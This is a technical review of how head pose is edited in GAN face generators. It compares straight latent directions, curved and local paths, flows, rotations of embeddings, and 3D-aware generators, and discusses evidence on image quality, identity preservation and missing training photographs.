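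A random code in Z consists of 512 numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its squared length is the sum of 512 squares that average 1 each, so its typical length is √512, or about 22.6. Lengths vary little around this value, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Almost all random codes therefore lie in a thin shell around the origin.

Distances from a boundary are much smaller, because the coordinate n·z is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. About 99.7% of random codes lie within three units of any given boundary through the origin, and fewer than one in a million lie more than five units away.

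Suppose a code of typical length lies on the boundary and moves five units along n. The move is at right angles to the code, so the new length is √(512 + 25), or about 23.2.

| Distance moved | New length | Random codes at least this far from the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.7 | 1 in 22 |
| 3 | 22.8 | 1 in 370 |
| 5 | 23.2 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 10 | 24.7 | fewer than 1 in 10²² |

After the code moves five units, its length is still ordinary, but its position along n is extremely rare. Karras and colleagues give 12 million images as the original length of a PGGAN training run. If the program drew one random code per image, only about seven codes in the run would lie five or more units from the boundary.

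### The distance effect

Shen and colleagues call the failure of long edits the distance effect. In their example, the face in the gender edit stopped resembling the original person beyond five units. They argue that this doesn't undermine their linear account of the latent space, because random sampling would almost never produce such extreme codes.

The five-unit threshold is a choice, and the paper doesn't report how many faces fail at each distance. The paper also proves an inequality about distances from a boundary, but it guarantees only that about 96% of codes lie within five units. The one-in-a-million figure comes directly from the normal distribution, not from this inequality.

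The arithmetic also applies to pose, because it holds for any direction, but faces may fail at a different distance. In PGGAN, the gender direction overlaps with the directions for age (a cosine of 0.49) and glasses (0.52), so moving the code five units along it also moves the code about 2.5 units towards an older face and 2.6 units towards glasses. The pose direction has a cosine of at most 0.06 with any of the other four, so the same move along it moves the code at most 0.3 units along any of them. A pose edit might therefore preserve the person's identity over a longer distance, but it might also fail sooner, since a turned head has to show parts of the face that the frontal view hides.

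### Straight lines on a sphere

In face generators of this kind, the length of the latent code does not affect the face. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017) introduced PGGAN, whose codes are random points on a 512-dimensional sphere. StyleGAN also rescales every z to a fixed length before the mapping network, so z and 2z give the same face.

As a code moves away from the boundary along n, rescaling turns its straight path into an arc around the sphere towards n. The arc covers 12.5° after five units and 24° after ten, and it can never exceed 90°. These are angles in latent space, not head angles. At 90° the code is n, scaled to the usual length. Shen and colleagues use n as the code for an "infinite" edit, which makes sense only if length doesn't matter.

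Every starting face approaches the same code at the end of this arc, so a long enough edit must erase the original person. But this can't explain a failure at five units, because rescaling has by then shrunk the rest of the code by only 2.4%, leaving nearly all the information about the original person intact. That failure more likely comes from how the generator responds to an unusually large coordinate along n.

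### Paths with an end-point

Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli argue in *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (2020) that a steering path should have an end. For example, if every object in the training photographs is centred, no path can shift an object very far without damaging the picture. A straight line has no end, so a code moved far enough along it becomes one that random sampling would almost never produce.

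They worked mainly with BigGAN and calculated their directions from the generator's weights. Its first layer turns a code into a coarse grid of features, y = Az + b. Let P be a matrix that shifts this grid by one cell or enlarges its centre. The best direction q makes A(z + q) + b as close as possible to P(Az + b), averaged over random codes. Since z averages to zero, the solution depends only on the weights:

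q = (AᵀD²A)⁻¹AᵀD²(P − I)b

I is the identity matrix, and D gives zero weight to cells that have no counterpart, such as the column left empty by a shift. Yaw has no matrix P of this kind, because turning a head doesn't just move the cells of a flat grid. A pose direction from another method can still be used with two of the three curved paths, the great circle and the small circle.

- **Neumann walk.** Each step replaces z with Mz + q, where M is a diagonal matrix that shrinks the code. With a single number, M = 0.8 and q = 1, a code starting at 0 moves to 1, 1.8 and 2.44, and approaches 5. In general the walk approaches (I − M)⁻¹q from any starting point.
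- **Great circle.** The code follows |z₀|(u cos t + v sin t), where v is the steering direction at unit length and u is the unit vector along the part of the starting code z₀ perpendicular to v. The length stays constant, and the path ends at |z₀|v.
- **Small circle.** Only two coordinates change, the one along v and one along a direction with little visible effect. The sum of their squares stays constant. If they start at 0.6 and 0.8, they end at 1 and 0.

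After five steps, the curved walks gave pictures with a better FID than straight lines did, but slightly smaller zooms and shifts. Over longer distances, straight lines led to distorted pictures, while the curved walks ended at plausible ones.

Zooming in on a dog along the great circle also moved it to the centre, because BigGAN's large dogs are nearly always centred. The small circle largely avoided this, with an average sideways shift of 0.01 of the picture's width, compared with 0.06 to 0.10 for the other walks. It also zoomed in the least, with the dog's bounding box filling 76% of the picture, compared with 80% to 85% for the others.

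### Whether a typical length extends the range

Keeping the length constant matters more in BigGAN than in a face generator. In the version that Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues used for their measurements, only 20 numbers of the code enter the first layer, and only these change during the walk. They form a vector with a typical length of about 4.5. A straight move of five units from the boundary raises this length to √(20 + 25), or 6.7, which is far outside the usual range. A walk along the great circle keeps the length constant and ends about 4.5 units from the boundary. The rest of the code doesn't change, so walks from different starting pictures still end at different points.

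A straight move of five units hardly changes the length of a 512-number latent code, and the generator rescales the code anyway. In the Z space of PGGAN or StyleGAN, the great circle therefore passes through the same faces as the straight line, but at different intervals. The great circle can't extend the range of a pose edit, and it ends 22.6 units from the boundary, where random codes never lie in practice.

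Other experiments confirm that a code of typical length can still produce a bad picture. The curved path in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks* keeps the code's length constant by rescaling it after every step, but Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues found that it led every picture of a given class to the same distorted image. *Diamond in the rough* (2021) moves codes around the latent sphere in small steps, also without changing their length, and shows unrecognisable images turning into faces.

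The small circle is safer because it also limits the coordinate along v. For a random code in Z, the endpoint is on average 1.25 units from the boundary, and about 1% of endpoints are more than three units away. But this also limits how far the face turns. If yaw were proportional to the coordinate and had FFHQ's standard deviation of about 17°, the average path would end at a yaw of 21°, which random faces often reach without steering.

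### The edge of W

A distance of five units has no fixed meaning in W, because the mapping network learns how to distribute the codes. To tell how unusual an edited code is, one first has to measure where ordinary codes lie. Shen and colleagues observed that long pose edits in StyleGAN's Z space changed the person's skin colour, while edits in W worked better.

Zhu, Abdal and colleagues (2020), in *Improved StyleGAN Embedding*, generated a million codes in W and found that the individual numbers in them had heavily skewed distributions. Much of this skew comes from the last operation in the mapping network, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.2 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying the negative numbers by 5 undoes this operation and makes the distributions nearly normal. Zhu and colleagues then rescaled the codes along their principal components so that every direction had a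 standard deviation of 1.

They tested this description by drawing codes from a normal distribution in the rescaled space and converting them back to W. The resulting pictures had an FID of 3.28, close to the 2.81 for pictures made from StyleGAN2's own random codes. Pictures made from a normal distribution fitted directly to W had an FID of 76.63.

Distance from the centre of the rescaled space therefore measures how unusual a code is, and it can differ greatly from distance in W. Steps of equal length in opposite directions in W can lead to an ordinary code and an extreme one. For example, if one of the numbers has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before the last operation, raising it from 0 to 1 in W moves it one standard deviation, while lowering it from 0 to −1 moves it five.

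"The edge of the latent space" can mean three things in W:

- **The region where codes become rare.** Wulff and Torralba (2020), in *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space*, found that pictures with artifacts tend to come from codes with unusually large values along the leading principal components. Shrinking only these large values removed many artifacts and preserved identity better than truncation did.
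- **An outer limit.** The inputs z all lie on a sphere of fixed size, so the mapping network can't produce arbitrarily large codes.
- **Gaps between ordinary codes.** Karras and colleagues measured how fast the picture changes along straight lines between random codes in W. The average was 234.0 along the whole line but 195.9 at its ends. They suggest that some points between two ordinary codes lie outside the set that the mapping network produces, and that the generator draws them badly.

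A rare latent code doesn't always ruin the picture, though. Härkönen and colleagues could change face roundness by 20 standard deviations, but head rotation failed after about two. A rare code probably does more damage when the direction has a large effect on the picture.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Escape From the Manifold*, tested whether edits last longer if the code stays among those that the mapping network can produce. Their method finds new directions for each face:

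1. Start with an input z and its code w.
2. Calculate how w responds to small changes in z, and choose one of the directions in which it responds most strongly.
3. Change z slightly to move w in that direction, and pass the new z through the mapping network.
4. Repeat from the new point, using the direction most similar to the last one.

Every code on this path comes from some z, so the path stays within the mapping network's output. Choi and colleagues compared it with the first two directions from GANSpace and SeFa in StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, moving codes by up to 12 units. They measured the FID of 10,000 edited faces at each distance. FID rose sharply at large distances with GANSpace and SeFa, but stayed much lower with the local directions. It stayed lower even when the code moved in a straight line along its local direction, which means much of the benefit came from choosing a direction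 for each face.

The result is relevant to pose because GANSpace's second direction turns the head. But Choi and colleagues didn't measure yaw, and their second local direction may change something else, so a better FID could mean that the heads turned less. FID gets worse when every head turns the same way, even if each face looks real, because FFHQ contains mostly frontal faces.

### Rare codes and rare photographs

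In Z, the effects of rare codes are hard to separate from the effects of rare photographs. Images generated from random codes have to match the frequencies in the training photographs, so if 2% of the photographs show heads turned by more than 40°, about 2% of codes should produce such heads. If yaw is again proportional to the coordinate along n, with a standard deviation of 17°, a code five units from the boundary corresponds to a yaw of 85°. The same normal distribution predicts 0.04 photographs with at least that much yaw in either direction among FFHQ's 70,000, so the generator would have had almost no such codes and no such photographs to learn from.

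The position of a code can affect the picture even when the training photographs stay the same. Wulff and Torralba found two W+ codes for each of 20 real faces, one with a penalty for unusual codes and one without. The codes found without the penalty reproduced the faces slightly better. But when 22 people compared pictures generated from the midpoints between pairs of codes, they preferred those from the penalized codes about 90% of the time. Both sets of pictures came from the same generator, so missing training photographs can't explain the difference. The test blended faces and didn't turn heads, so it doesn't show how much the position of a code limits yaw.

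Training a generator on a wider range of codes doesn't teach it views that are missing from its training photographs. *Image Generation with a Sphere Encoder* (2026) describes a generator that learns to reproduce each photograph from many noisy versions of its code, so that the training codes spread over the whole latent sphere. If none of the photographs showed a profile, the generator would still have no profile to learn from.

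Retraining on more photographs of turned heads can't separate the two causes, because it also changes which codes produce large angles. A better experiment would use one generator to compare faces from random codes with steered faces at the same measured yaw, such as 40°. If the steered faces looked worse, moving along the line must have taken their codes to a bad region, since random codes can produce the same view. If both looked equally bad, a lack of training photographs at that angle would be the more likely cause.

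A second experiment could continue training an FFHQ generator on codes shifted far along n, without adding photographs. If the only problem were that the generator had not been trained on such codes, the heads should keep turning and look realistic. If the problem were the limited range of poses in the photographs, the faces might become realistic but stop turning, because the discriminator would still penalise views missing from FFHQ.

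## Changes of identity and expression, and curved paths that try to prevent them

Moving a latent code along a head-pose direction can produce the intended yaw but also change the person's smile, hair or identity. No fixed direction can prevent all of these changes, so several research teams use curved paths through latent space or choose a different direction for each face.

### What changes along with yaw

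Early measurements suggested that yaw is nearly independent of other properties. In PGGAN, Shen and colleagues found cosines of −0.04 to −0.06 between the pose direction and their directions for smiling, age, gender and glasses. These values are close to chance, since two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.04. Across half a million generated faces, the pose score was also almost uncorrelated with the other four scores (0.00 to −0.02).

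People in the LPFF and FFHQ photographs smile more often when they face the camera, so editing the pose should change the smile too.

Both findings can be true. Suppose 60% of people smile when they face the camera, and 40% smile when they are turned 40° to the left or 40° to the right. Left-facing and right-facing heads then smile equally often, so the correlation between smiling and yaw is zero. But smiling still depends on the size of the turn. Shen and colleagues compared left with right, and a comparison of frontal heads with profiles could have given a different answer. (PGGAN also learned from other photographs, CelebA-HQ, where the pattern may be weaker.)

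When a head turns, alignment shifts the framing sideways and changes its scale. The shift reverses between left and right turns, but the change of scale does not. Wang and colleagues found a cosine of 0.50 between the StyleGAN directions for yaw and nose position. Much of this overlap is geometric, since turning a head moves the nose across the picture.

Pitch lacks the left-right symmetry of yaw, so a straight direction for another property can easily include some change in pitch. When Choi and colleagues moved codes far along GANSpace's direction for glasses, the head also tilted up.

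The five properties that Shen and colleagues measured did not include identity or hair, so the small cosines are not evidence that a pose edit preserves them. *Pose and Facial Expression Transfer by using StyleGAN* warns that a learned pose direction may change a person's expression, hairstyle or even identity.

### Conditional projection

Shen and colleagues proposed a simple correction for unwanted changes. If n₁ is the direction for the property to change and n₂ the direction for the property to keep, they replace n₁ with

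n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂

This subtracts the part of n₁ along n₂. The new vector is perpendicular to n₂, because n₂ᵀn₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)(n₂ᵀn₂) = 0. If the second property depends only on distance along n₂, the edit no longer affects it. To keep several properties fixed, the method subtracts the part of n₁ in the span of their directions.

In PGGAN, the age and gender directions overlap, with a cosine of 0.49. The corrected vector moves the code 0.76 units along the age direction and none along the gender direction. In the example pictures, faces that became male as they aged with the original vector kept their gender with the corrected one.

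The cosine between the pose and smiling directions is only −0.04, so the correction rotates the pose direction by about 2°. After a move of five units, the corrected latent code is 0.2 units from the uncorrected one.

An edit may need correction even when the cosine between the two directions is small. In StyleGAN's W space, Shen and colleagues found an age direction that also added glasses, although it was almost perpendicular to the glasses direction. Projection therefore subtracted almost nothing, and the edit still added glasses. They suggest that the generator had learned age and glasses together as one style.

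Projection also fails when a property depends on the size of the turn. As in the earlier example of jaw width, let a code have two numbers, with yaw equal to 10w₁ degrees, and let

smile = w₂ − 0.05w₁²

A turn of 40° in either direction weakens the smile by 0.8. If left and right turns are equally common, the best straight direction for smiling is (0, 1). This is already perpendicular to the yaw direction (1, 0), so projection changes nothing.

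Tilting the yaw direction to (1, 0.2) would restore the smile at 40° to the right. But turning left subtracts the same vector, so the smile would fall by 1.6 instead of 0.8 at 40° to the left. Using one direction for each side would fix both turns at 40° but make the smile too strong at 20°. Only a parabolic path, with w₂ rising by 0.05w₁², keeps the smile constant at every angle.

### A new direction at every step

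Wang and colleagues' method, Hijack-GAN, can follow such a curve. It does not need access to the inside of the generator:

1. Generate many faces from known codes in Z and score each one, using a pose estimator for yaw and pitch.
2. Train a second network, the proxy, to predict the scores directly from the code.
3. At the current code, calculate how each predicted score responds to small changes in the code. This gives one direction, or gradient, per property.
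4. Find the direction that changes yaw fastest among those perpendicular to the gradients of the properties to keep.
5. Take a small step and repeat from step 3.

Step 4 is conditional projection with local directions. In the smile example, the gradient of the smile is (0, 1) for a frontal head but (−0.4, 1) at 40°. The direction that changes yaw without changing the smile is therefore (1, 0) for a frontal head and (1, 0.4) at 40°. A path made of many such steps follows the parabola.

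The result depends on how accurately the proxy predicts the properties. Wang and colleagues tested how well each method's directions predicted the change in a score from one step to the next. Their gradients had smaller average errors than InterFaceGAN's fixed directions for glasses, gender and age, but a larger average error for smiling (2.03 against 1.55). They suggest the smiling error was larger because they discarded ambiguous faces when training the proxy. A pose edit that relies on this proxy might therefore preserve the smile poorly.

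For edits of properties other than pose, the curved path produced better pictures in StyleGAN than InterFaceGAN's straight path. When both methods tried to keep other properties fixed, the curved path had an FID of 14.9 and the straight one 21.5, compared with 11.1 for unedited faces. The curved path also changed the picture more smoothly in StyleGAN, but not consistently in PGGAN, where Wang and colleagues think the relations are closer to linear.

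The paper's only results for pose are pictures. Each turn takes a thousand small steps, which add up to a path ten units long and hold the other angle and four facial properties fixed. The paper doesn't specify the angle at which artifacts appear, and it reports no pose error, identity similarity or comparison with a straight pose direction.

### Holding identity fixed

Identity is harder to hold fixed than a smile because a face-recognition network describes it with hundreds of numbers. In *Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)*, Balakrishnan, Gadde and colleagues (2022) developed a method for properties described by many numbers and tested it on StyleGAN2.

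Let x be the features to change and y the features to keep. A small step δ in the code changes them by about J_xδ and J_yδ, where the matrices J_x and J_y record how each feature responds to each number in the code. A good step makes

δᵀJ_xᵀJ_xδ

as large as possible for its length, while keeping δᵀJ_yᵀJ_yδ close to zero. The ratio of these two expressions is called a Rayleigh quotient.

If some steps leave y unchanged, the denominator is zero and the ratio has no maximum. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore first find the directions that hardly change y, then choose among them the ones that change x most. This second stage is an eigenvector calculation like SeFa's, but for one face and only within the directions found in the first stage. A network's description of identity can contain as many numbers as the code, so there may be no direction that preserves all of them, and a tolerance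 setting determines how much change to accept.

After each step, the program recalculates the allowed directions and projects the previous direction onto them. Each recalculation evaluates the features 1,025 times, twice for each of the code's 512 numbers and once for the starting point.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also tested the method without recalculation, moving the code in a straight line along the initial direction. They followed five paths from each of 50 faces, changing either the hair or the positions of 468 facial landmarks. For about the same change in hair or landmarks, the paths with recalculation changed identity less. This is good evidence that curving a path helps preserve identity, because both kinds of path begin in the same direction. But neither edit was specifically a head turn.

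The pose comparison tested recalculated, curved paths against fixed InterFaceGAN-type directions, with age, smiling and gender held constant. The two methods looked about equally good on most faces, but the curved paths failed more often overall, especially when the edit changed gender. The comparison used only pictures, gave no pose errors or angles, and did not hold identity fixed, so it doesn't show whether the improvement in identity carries over to yaw.

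### Paths from a flow

To keep other properties constant, *StyleFlow* learns which codes go with each combination of properties, then generates a code for the same combination with only the yaw changed.

Its main component is a continuous normalizing flow, a network that gradually transforms a random vector z into a code w and can run backwards. If a is the list of properties, the vector moves according to

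dz/dt = φ(z, t, a)

where φ is the trained network and t measures progress through the transformation. Training makes the observed codes as probable as possible given their properties:

log p(w | a) = log p(z₀) − ∫ tr(∂φ/∂z) dt

Here z₀ is the random starting vector, and the integral corrects for how the flow stretches or compresses the space. The list a contains 17 numbers: yaw, pitch, age, gender, glasses, facial hair, expression, baldness and nine values for lighting.

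An edit takes four steps:

1. Measure the properties of the original face.
2. Run the flow backwards from w with these properties to find z₀.
3. Change only the yaw in the list, then run the flow forwards from the same z₀.
4. Use the new code in the first four layers and keep the original code in the rest.

If turned heads smile less in the training faces, then asking the flow for a turned head with the same expression should produce a code that compensates for the weaker smile. In the smile example, the flow would raise w₂ by 0.05w₁². Identity and hairstyle are not in the list of properties, so z₀ has to preserve them. When the flow was trained on only one property at a time, an edit meant to change only pose also changed the person's identity. Training on all the properties together reduced this problem.

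The next table gives identity similarity after a pose edit. The values are cosine similarities between a face-recognition network's embeddings of the face before and after the edit.

| Method | Generated faces | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| InterFaceGAN | 0.940 | 0.899 |
| GANSpace | 0.939 | 0.961 |
| Flow, all layers | 0.952 | not given |
| Flow, first four layers | 0.966 | 0.967 |

Small differences in average similarity can mean large differences in how often the network accepts a face as the same person. After three successive edits, average similarities of 0.895, 0.902 and 0.941 corresponded to acceptance rates of 30%, 55% and 95%. By that standard, the straight pose edits kept most generated faces recognisable, while InterFaceGAN probably made many of the people in the real photographs unrecognisable.

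About half of the flow's advantage over InterFaceGAN on generated faces comes from restricting the edit to the early layers, which a straight direction can do too. GANSpace already does this, and it nearly matches the flow on real photographs. Its pose edit moved two standard deviations along the component on those photographs, within the range where Härkönen and colleagues found that it worked well. On the generated faces, the edit moved three standard deviations, and GANSpace's similarity was clearly lower than the flow's. The two sets of faces differ, but these results suggest that the flow preserves identity better mainly on longer edits.

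*StyleFlow* also measures whether other edits disturb the pose. One sequence changed the expression and then the pose, and another changed the pose and then the lighting. The final yaw should be the same in both, but it differed by 10.2 for InterFaceGAN and 10.5 for GANSpace, presumably in degrees, and by only 1.6 for the flow. Adding fixed vectors gives the same code in any order, so the order of the edits can't explain the large differences, and the straight directions for expression or lighting must have turned the head.

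This is not an error relative to a requested angle, but *Expressive Talking Head Video Encoding in StyleGAN2 Latent-Space* gives some evidence about that kind of error. Feeding yaw and pitch values measured from video frames into the flow produced inaccurate poses and a jittering head. Searching instead for the values that made each picture match its frame roughly halved the average pose loss over five videos, from 35.4 to 17.1 (the paper gives no unit). Some of the mismatch may come from differences between pose estimators, but the flow's yaw setting is evidently not an accurate scale in degrees.

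### Rotating an embedding

*ReDirTrans*, by Jin, Wang and colleagues, turns heads and eyes by rotating an embedding, a smaller set of numbers that a network extracts from the latent code. This method takes the desired pitch and yaw directly, whereas a straight direction needs a multiplier with no fixed meaning in degrees.

1. A network extracts the head's embedding e from the code and estimates the current pitch and yaw, c.
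2. A rotation matrix R undoes the current pose: e₀ = R(c)⁻¹e.
3. A second rotation applies the target pose c′: e′ = R(c′)e₀.
4. Another network converts both e and e′ back into the latent space. The program subtracts the first result from the code and adds the second.

Only the pose passes through the embedding, so compression doesn't degrade the rest of the code. In StyleGAN's W+ space, the method has a separate copy for each of the 18 parts of the code, and gives more weight to the parts that let it estimate the angle accurately.

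A rotation can make the corrections that a straight direction can't. Rotating the point (1, 0) by θ gives (cos θ, sin θ). If step 4 were linear, a turn from the front would add

u sin θ − v(1 − cos θ)

to the code, where u and v are fixed vectors. The first term reverses between left and right turns, but the second is the same for both. The second term is also about 15 times larger at 40° than at 10°, so it could restore a smile that fades with the size of the turn. In practice, step 4 uses a trained network, so the path can take other shapes.

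Jin and colleagues trained a generator of 128×128 pixel faces together with each editing method and measured accuracy. One competing method, VecGAN, uses a straight direction. The table gives the angle between the head poses in the edited picture and the target photograph.

| Test photographs | Straight direction | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| GazeCapture | 0.824° | 0.753° |
| MPIIFaceGaze | 1.242° | 0.985° |

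The rotation was more accurate in both tests, by 9% and 21%, though both methods had small errors. A straight direction can evidently work very well when the generator learns to use it. The two methods' images were about equally close to the targets, and turning the head disturbed the gaze only slightly less with the rotation (2.16° versus 2.21° on GazeCapture).

For StyleGAN, Jin and colleagues show pictures but report no pose errors. The largest head angles in their examples are 30° for pitch and yaw together, a combination that is rare in random FFHQ faces. But straight directions can also reach a yaw of 30° alone. Jin and colleagues trained the system to preserve identity but do not report an identity similarity, so their results don't show whether its rotations preserve identity better than a straight direction would.

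### Learning from pairs of photographs

*Pose and Facial Expression Transfer by using StyleGAN* gives the most direct recent comparison with vector arithmetic. Its method takes the pose and expression from one photograph and the identity from another. A separate encoder processes each photograph, and a single linear layer combines their outputs into a W+ code. Training uses video frames and keeps StyleGAN2 fixed.

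Because the last layer is linear, the combined code has the form

w = M₁p + M₂q + b

where p describes the pose and expression, and q the identity. A given source photograph therefore contributes the same vector, M₁p, to the code of every person. But p comes from a nonlinear encoder, so the codes for a series of angles need not lie on a straight line.

The baseline instead adds the difference between a frame's code and the average code of its video. The average includes a mirrored copy of every frame, so that the average head faces forward. The table compares the two approaches on videos of 120 people. The pose error is the average of the yaw and pitch errors, and the expression score is a correlation between facial movements in the source and generated videos.

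| Method | Pose error | Identity similarity | Expression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector arithmetic, pSp encoder | 8.49° | 0.671 | 0.656 |
| Vector arithmetic, e4e encoder | 8.72° | 0.563 | 0.621 |
| Trained transfer | 7.67° | 0.801 | 0.620 |

The trained method improves identity much more than pose, and does slightly worse on expression than the better baseline. Its identity similarity is close to the 0.83 that inversion alone achieves, so there is little room to do better with that encoder. However, training penalised identity changes with ArcFace, the same face-recognition network that supplies the scores, which may favour the trained method. (These scores are also not comparable with those for the flow, which come from another network.)

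The improvement also does not require a curved path. The straight directions that Bounareli and colleagues trained on edited images had pose errors of about one or two degrees, though with a different generator and test. A penalty on identity changes during training may matter more than the shape of the path.

In *High-Quality Facial Pose Generation with Latent Space Processing*, Cheng, Siu and Chan attribute the loss of quality at large angles to the nonlinearity of the latent space. They train a model to find a complicated path for turning a face, and use mirrored faces to make up for missing training pairs. The project page shows the rotation in videos but gives no pose errors, identity similarities or maximum angles. Mirroring can help separate yaw from identity, since both pictures show nearly the same person with the same expression. But the two heads are turned by the same amount in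 opposite directions, so the pair doesn't show how a face changes between the front and profile.

### How much W bends

Choi and colleagues tested whether the same directions are important throughout StyleGAN2's W space. They compared the spaces spanned by their editing method's k strongest local directions at different latent codes.

The comparison uses principal angles. Two planes in three dimensions that meet at 30° have principal angles of 0° and 30°, because they share a line. One measure of distance is the square root of the sum of the squared angles. The other is the sine of the largest angle, which is 0.5 in this example.

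Both distances were much larger between random codes than between neighbouring ones, so the important directions change across W. Both were still smaller between random codes than between random sets of directions, so these directions are partly aligned across W. GANSpace's directions were closer to the local directions than the local directions at two random codes were to each other. A fixed direction can therefore capture only part of the common structure.

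The bends may not be smooth, because the mapping network is made of operations that are linear on either side of a threshold. It therefore divides Z into regions and maps each one to a flat piece of W. The important directions stay the same within a region and change at its borders.

These measurements cover all the strong directions together, so the direction for yaw could stay nearly constant while those for hair or lighting rotate. One rotated direction is enough to make the second distance large. The curvature of W is also distinct from the curvature of the path that preserves a person. In the smile example, the path would have to be a parabola even if the codes filled a plane.

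*StyleFlow* measured paths directly, though its figures combine several kinds of edit. The direction from the original code to the edited code varied considerably between faces, by up to 36°. Each path was only moderately curved, lying on average about 1.5 units from the straight line between its endpoints. That is roughly 12% of the length of an edit, if the paper's figure of 12.5 is the average length.

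### Whether bending turns the head farther

The straight and curved paths in that comparison end at the same code, so they produce the same final picture. The curved path preserved hairstyles, clothes and head coverings for longer along the way, but it did not reach a larger angle. Choosing a suitable endpoint for each face affects the final picture more than the choice of path does.

The local directions from Choi and colleagues and the length-preserving walks in BigGAN kept picture quality higher over long distances, but neither result shows that a head would turn farther. No one has measured the largest usable yaw on straight and curved paths starting from the same faces.

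The evidence so far suggests that curving the path mainly preserves identity within the range of poses the generator can already produce. This can still extend the useful range when identity must be preserved. If a straight edit produces realistic heads up to 45° but changes the person after 30°, a curved path that preserves the person up to 45° adds 15° of usable yaw. A curved path does not add views that the generator never learned. Wang and colleagues expect their method to produce arbitrary poses only if the training data make them feasible. *Expressive Talking Head Video Encoding in StyleGAN2 Latent-Space* still had difficulty with profiles despite using curved paths, and attributes this to how few profiles FFHQ contains. The flow had even fewer to learn from, because its 10,000 training faces were generated with a truncation of 0.7. If truncation reduces yaw in proportion and FFHQ's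 yaws are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 17°, only about eight of those faces were turned by more than 40°.

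## Generators told the camera angle, and diffusion models

3D-aware generators offer a way to test whether moving along straight lines in latent space is the only reason StyleGAN heads fail at large angles. If it is, a generator that rotates heads without such lines should succeed. 3D-aware generators turn a latent code into a three-dimensional head and show it from any requested camera position, so the code can stay the same while the view changes. *Efficient Geometry-aware 3D Generative Adversarial Networks* (Chan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced EG3D, on which most later work of this kind builds.

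### How EG3D turns a head

EG3D makes a picture in five steps:

1. A mapping network turns a random input z and a set of camera parameters into a code w.
2. A StyleGAN2 generator turns w into three square planes of features, which cross at right angles inside the head.
3. To describe a point in space, the program projects it onto each plane, reads the features there and adds them up. A small network turns the sum into a density and a set of colour features.
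4. The program follows a ray from the camera through each pixel and combines the points along it.
5. Another network enlarges the result from 128×128 to 512×512 pixels.

In step 4, if σ(t) is the density at distance t from the camera and f(t) holds the colour features, the value of the pixel is

∫ σ(t) exp(−∫₀ᵗ σ(s) ds) f(t) dt

The exponential is the share of light that gets past everything nearer to the camera, so a dense point such as the tip of the nose hides whatever is behind it.

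To turn the head, the program keeps the code w the same and repeats the last two steps with the camera in a new place. At distance r and yaw θ, the camera is at (r sin θ, 0, r cos θ), which is the same point for 370° as for 10°.

The mapping network needs the camera parameters in step 1 so that the generator can match FFHQ's link between smiling and facing the camera. But with this information, the generator can also learn to produce a flat picture that always faces the camera. Chan and colleagues prevented this by replacing the step 1 parameters with those of a random photograph at least half of the time during training. To turn a finished head, they keep the step 1 parameters fixed and move only the camera in step 4.

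The discriminator also receives the camera parameters. Without them, the generator produced heads that were images on a flat surface. Very rough values were enough to prevent this, and the heads had accurate shapes even when Chan and colleagues added noise three times as large as the natural variation in the camera parameters.

### Steep views from EG3D

Chan and colleagues found that EG3D produced reasonable views at the edges of FFHQ's range of poses. They found these views better than those of GIRAFFE, an earlier 3D-aware generator whose images broke down instead of turning further. However, they labelled the views by how rare the pose is in FFHQ, not in degrees.

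Wu and colleagues, who collected the LPFF photographs of turned heads, found that EG3D trained on FFHQ produced distorted and blurred faces at steep angles. Some heads had no ears and merged with the background, like a relief on a wall. Three other 3D-aware generators trained on FFHQ also produced obvious artifacts at these angles.

Wu and colleagues then retrained EG3D with LPFF added and compared the models by FID (lower is better). Chan and colleagues had calculated FID with the same camera in steps 1 and 4, so the mapping network always received the angle of the final view. Wu and colleagues instead fixed the step 1 camera at the average position and moved only the step 4 camera, taking its positions from FFHQ for ordinary poses and from LPFF for large ones.

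| Training photographs | FID at ordinary poses | FID at large poses |
|---|---|---|
| FFHQ | 6.5 | 23.6 |
| FFHQ + LPFF | 8.0 | 20.9 |
| FFHQ, rare poses repeated | 6.6 | 20.1 |
| FFHQ + LPFF, rare poses repeated | 9.8 | 16.8 |

Adding LPFF lowered the FID at large poses by 11% without repeated photographs and by 16% with them. Repeating FFHQ's rare photographs helped about as much as adding LPFF. Models evidently don't learn everything they could about turned heads from ordinary training on FFHQ, although the models with repeated photographs were also trained for longer.

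The scores at ordinary poses got worse, from 6.5 to 8.0 without repetition. Wu and colleagues attribute this mainly to a bug in the original EG3D, which used the horizontal plane twice and left out one of the vertical planes. Correcting the bug halved the capacity of the horizontal plane, which they think weakened frontal faces. A corrected model trained on FFHQ alone scored 7.7 at ordinary poses and 24.0 at large ones. The correction therefore accounts for most of the decline at ordinary poses but none of the improvement at large ones. They attribute the further rise to 9.8 to the repeated photographs, which change the mix of faces the model produces at moderate angles.

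### Missing photographs and the form of the path

None of these heads turned along a latent direction, so a bend in the latent space can't explain why they were distorted. The improvement with LPFF indicates that missing photographs were part of the cause, as they were for StyleGAN.

This doesn't rule out the straight line as a source of error in StyleGAN, where both faults could be present. EG3D also has its own problems at large angles. Its training needs a camera position for every photograph, and pose estimators are least reliable for strongly turned heads. Its three planes may also represent some parts of a head poorly. The errors that remain after adding LPFF could come from inaccurate camera positions, the three planes, or still having too few photographs.

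The comparison is more informative about identity. A moving camera shows the same head from another side, so the person should stay the same. Chan and colleagues report an average identity similarity between random views of the same face of 0.77 for EG3D and 0.58 for a generator that converts StyleGAN2's faces into 3D shapes. In tests by Wu and colleagues, adding LPFF raised EG3D's similarity only from 0.77 to 0.80, and the corrected planes account for nearly all of that gain. In StyleGAN, adding the same photographs made side faces realistic, but the straight edit still changed the person. More photographs therefore seem to help mainly with realism at large angles, while preserving identity depends more on how the generator turns the head.

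The evidence on identity is incomplete, though. Wu and colleagues measured identity only at ordinary camera positions, because face recognition is unreliable at extreme ones, and they judged StyleGAN's identity changes by eye. They trained both kinds of generator on the same photographs but did not compare the two at equal angles.

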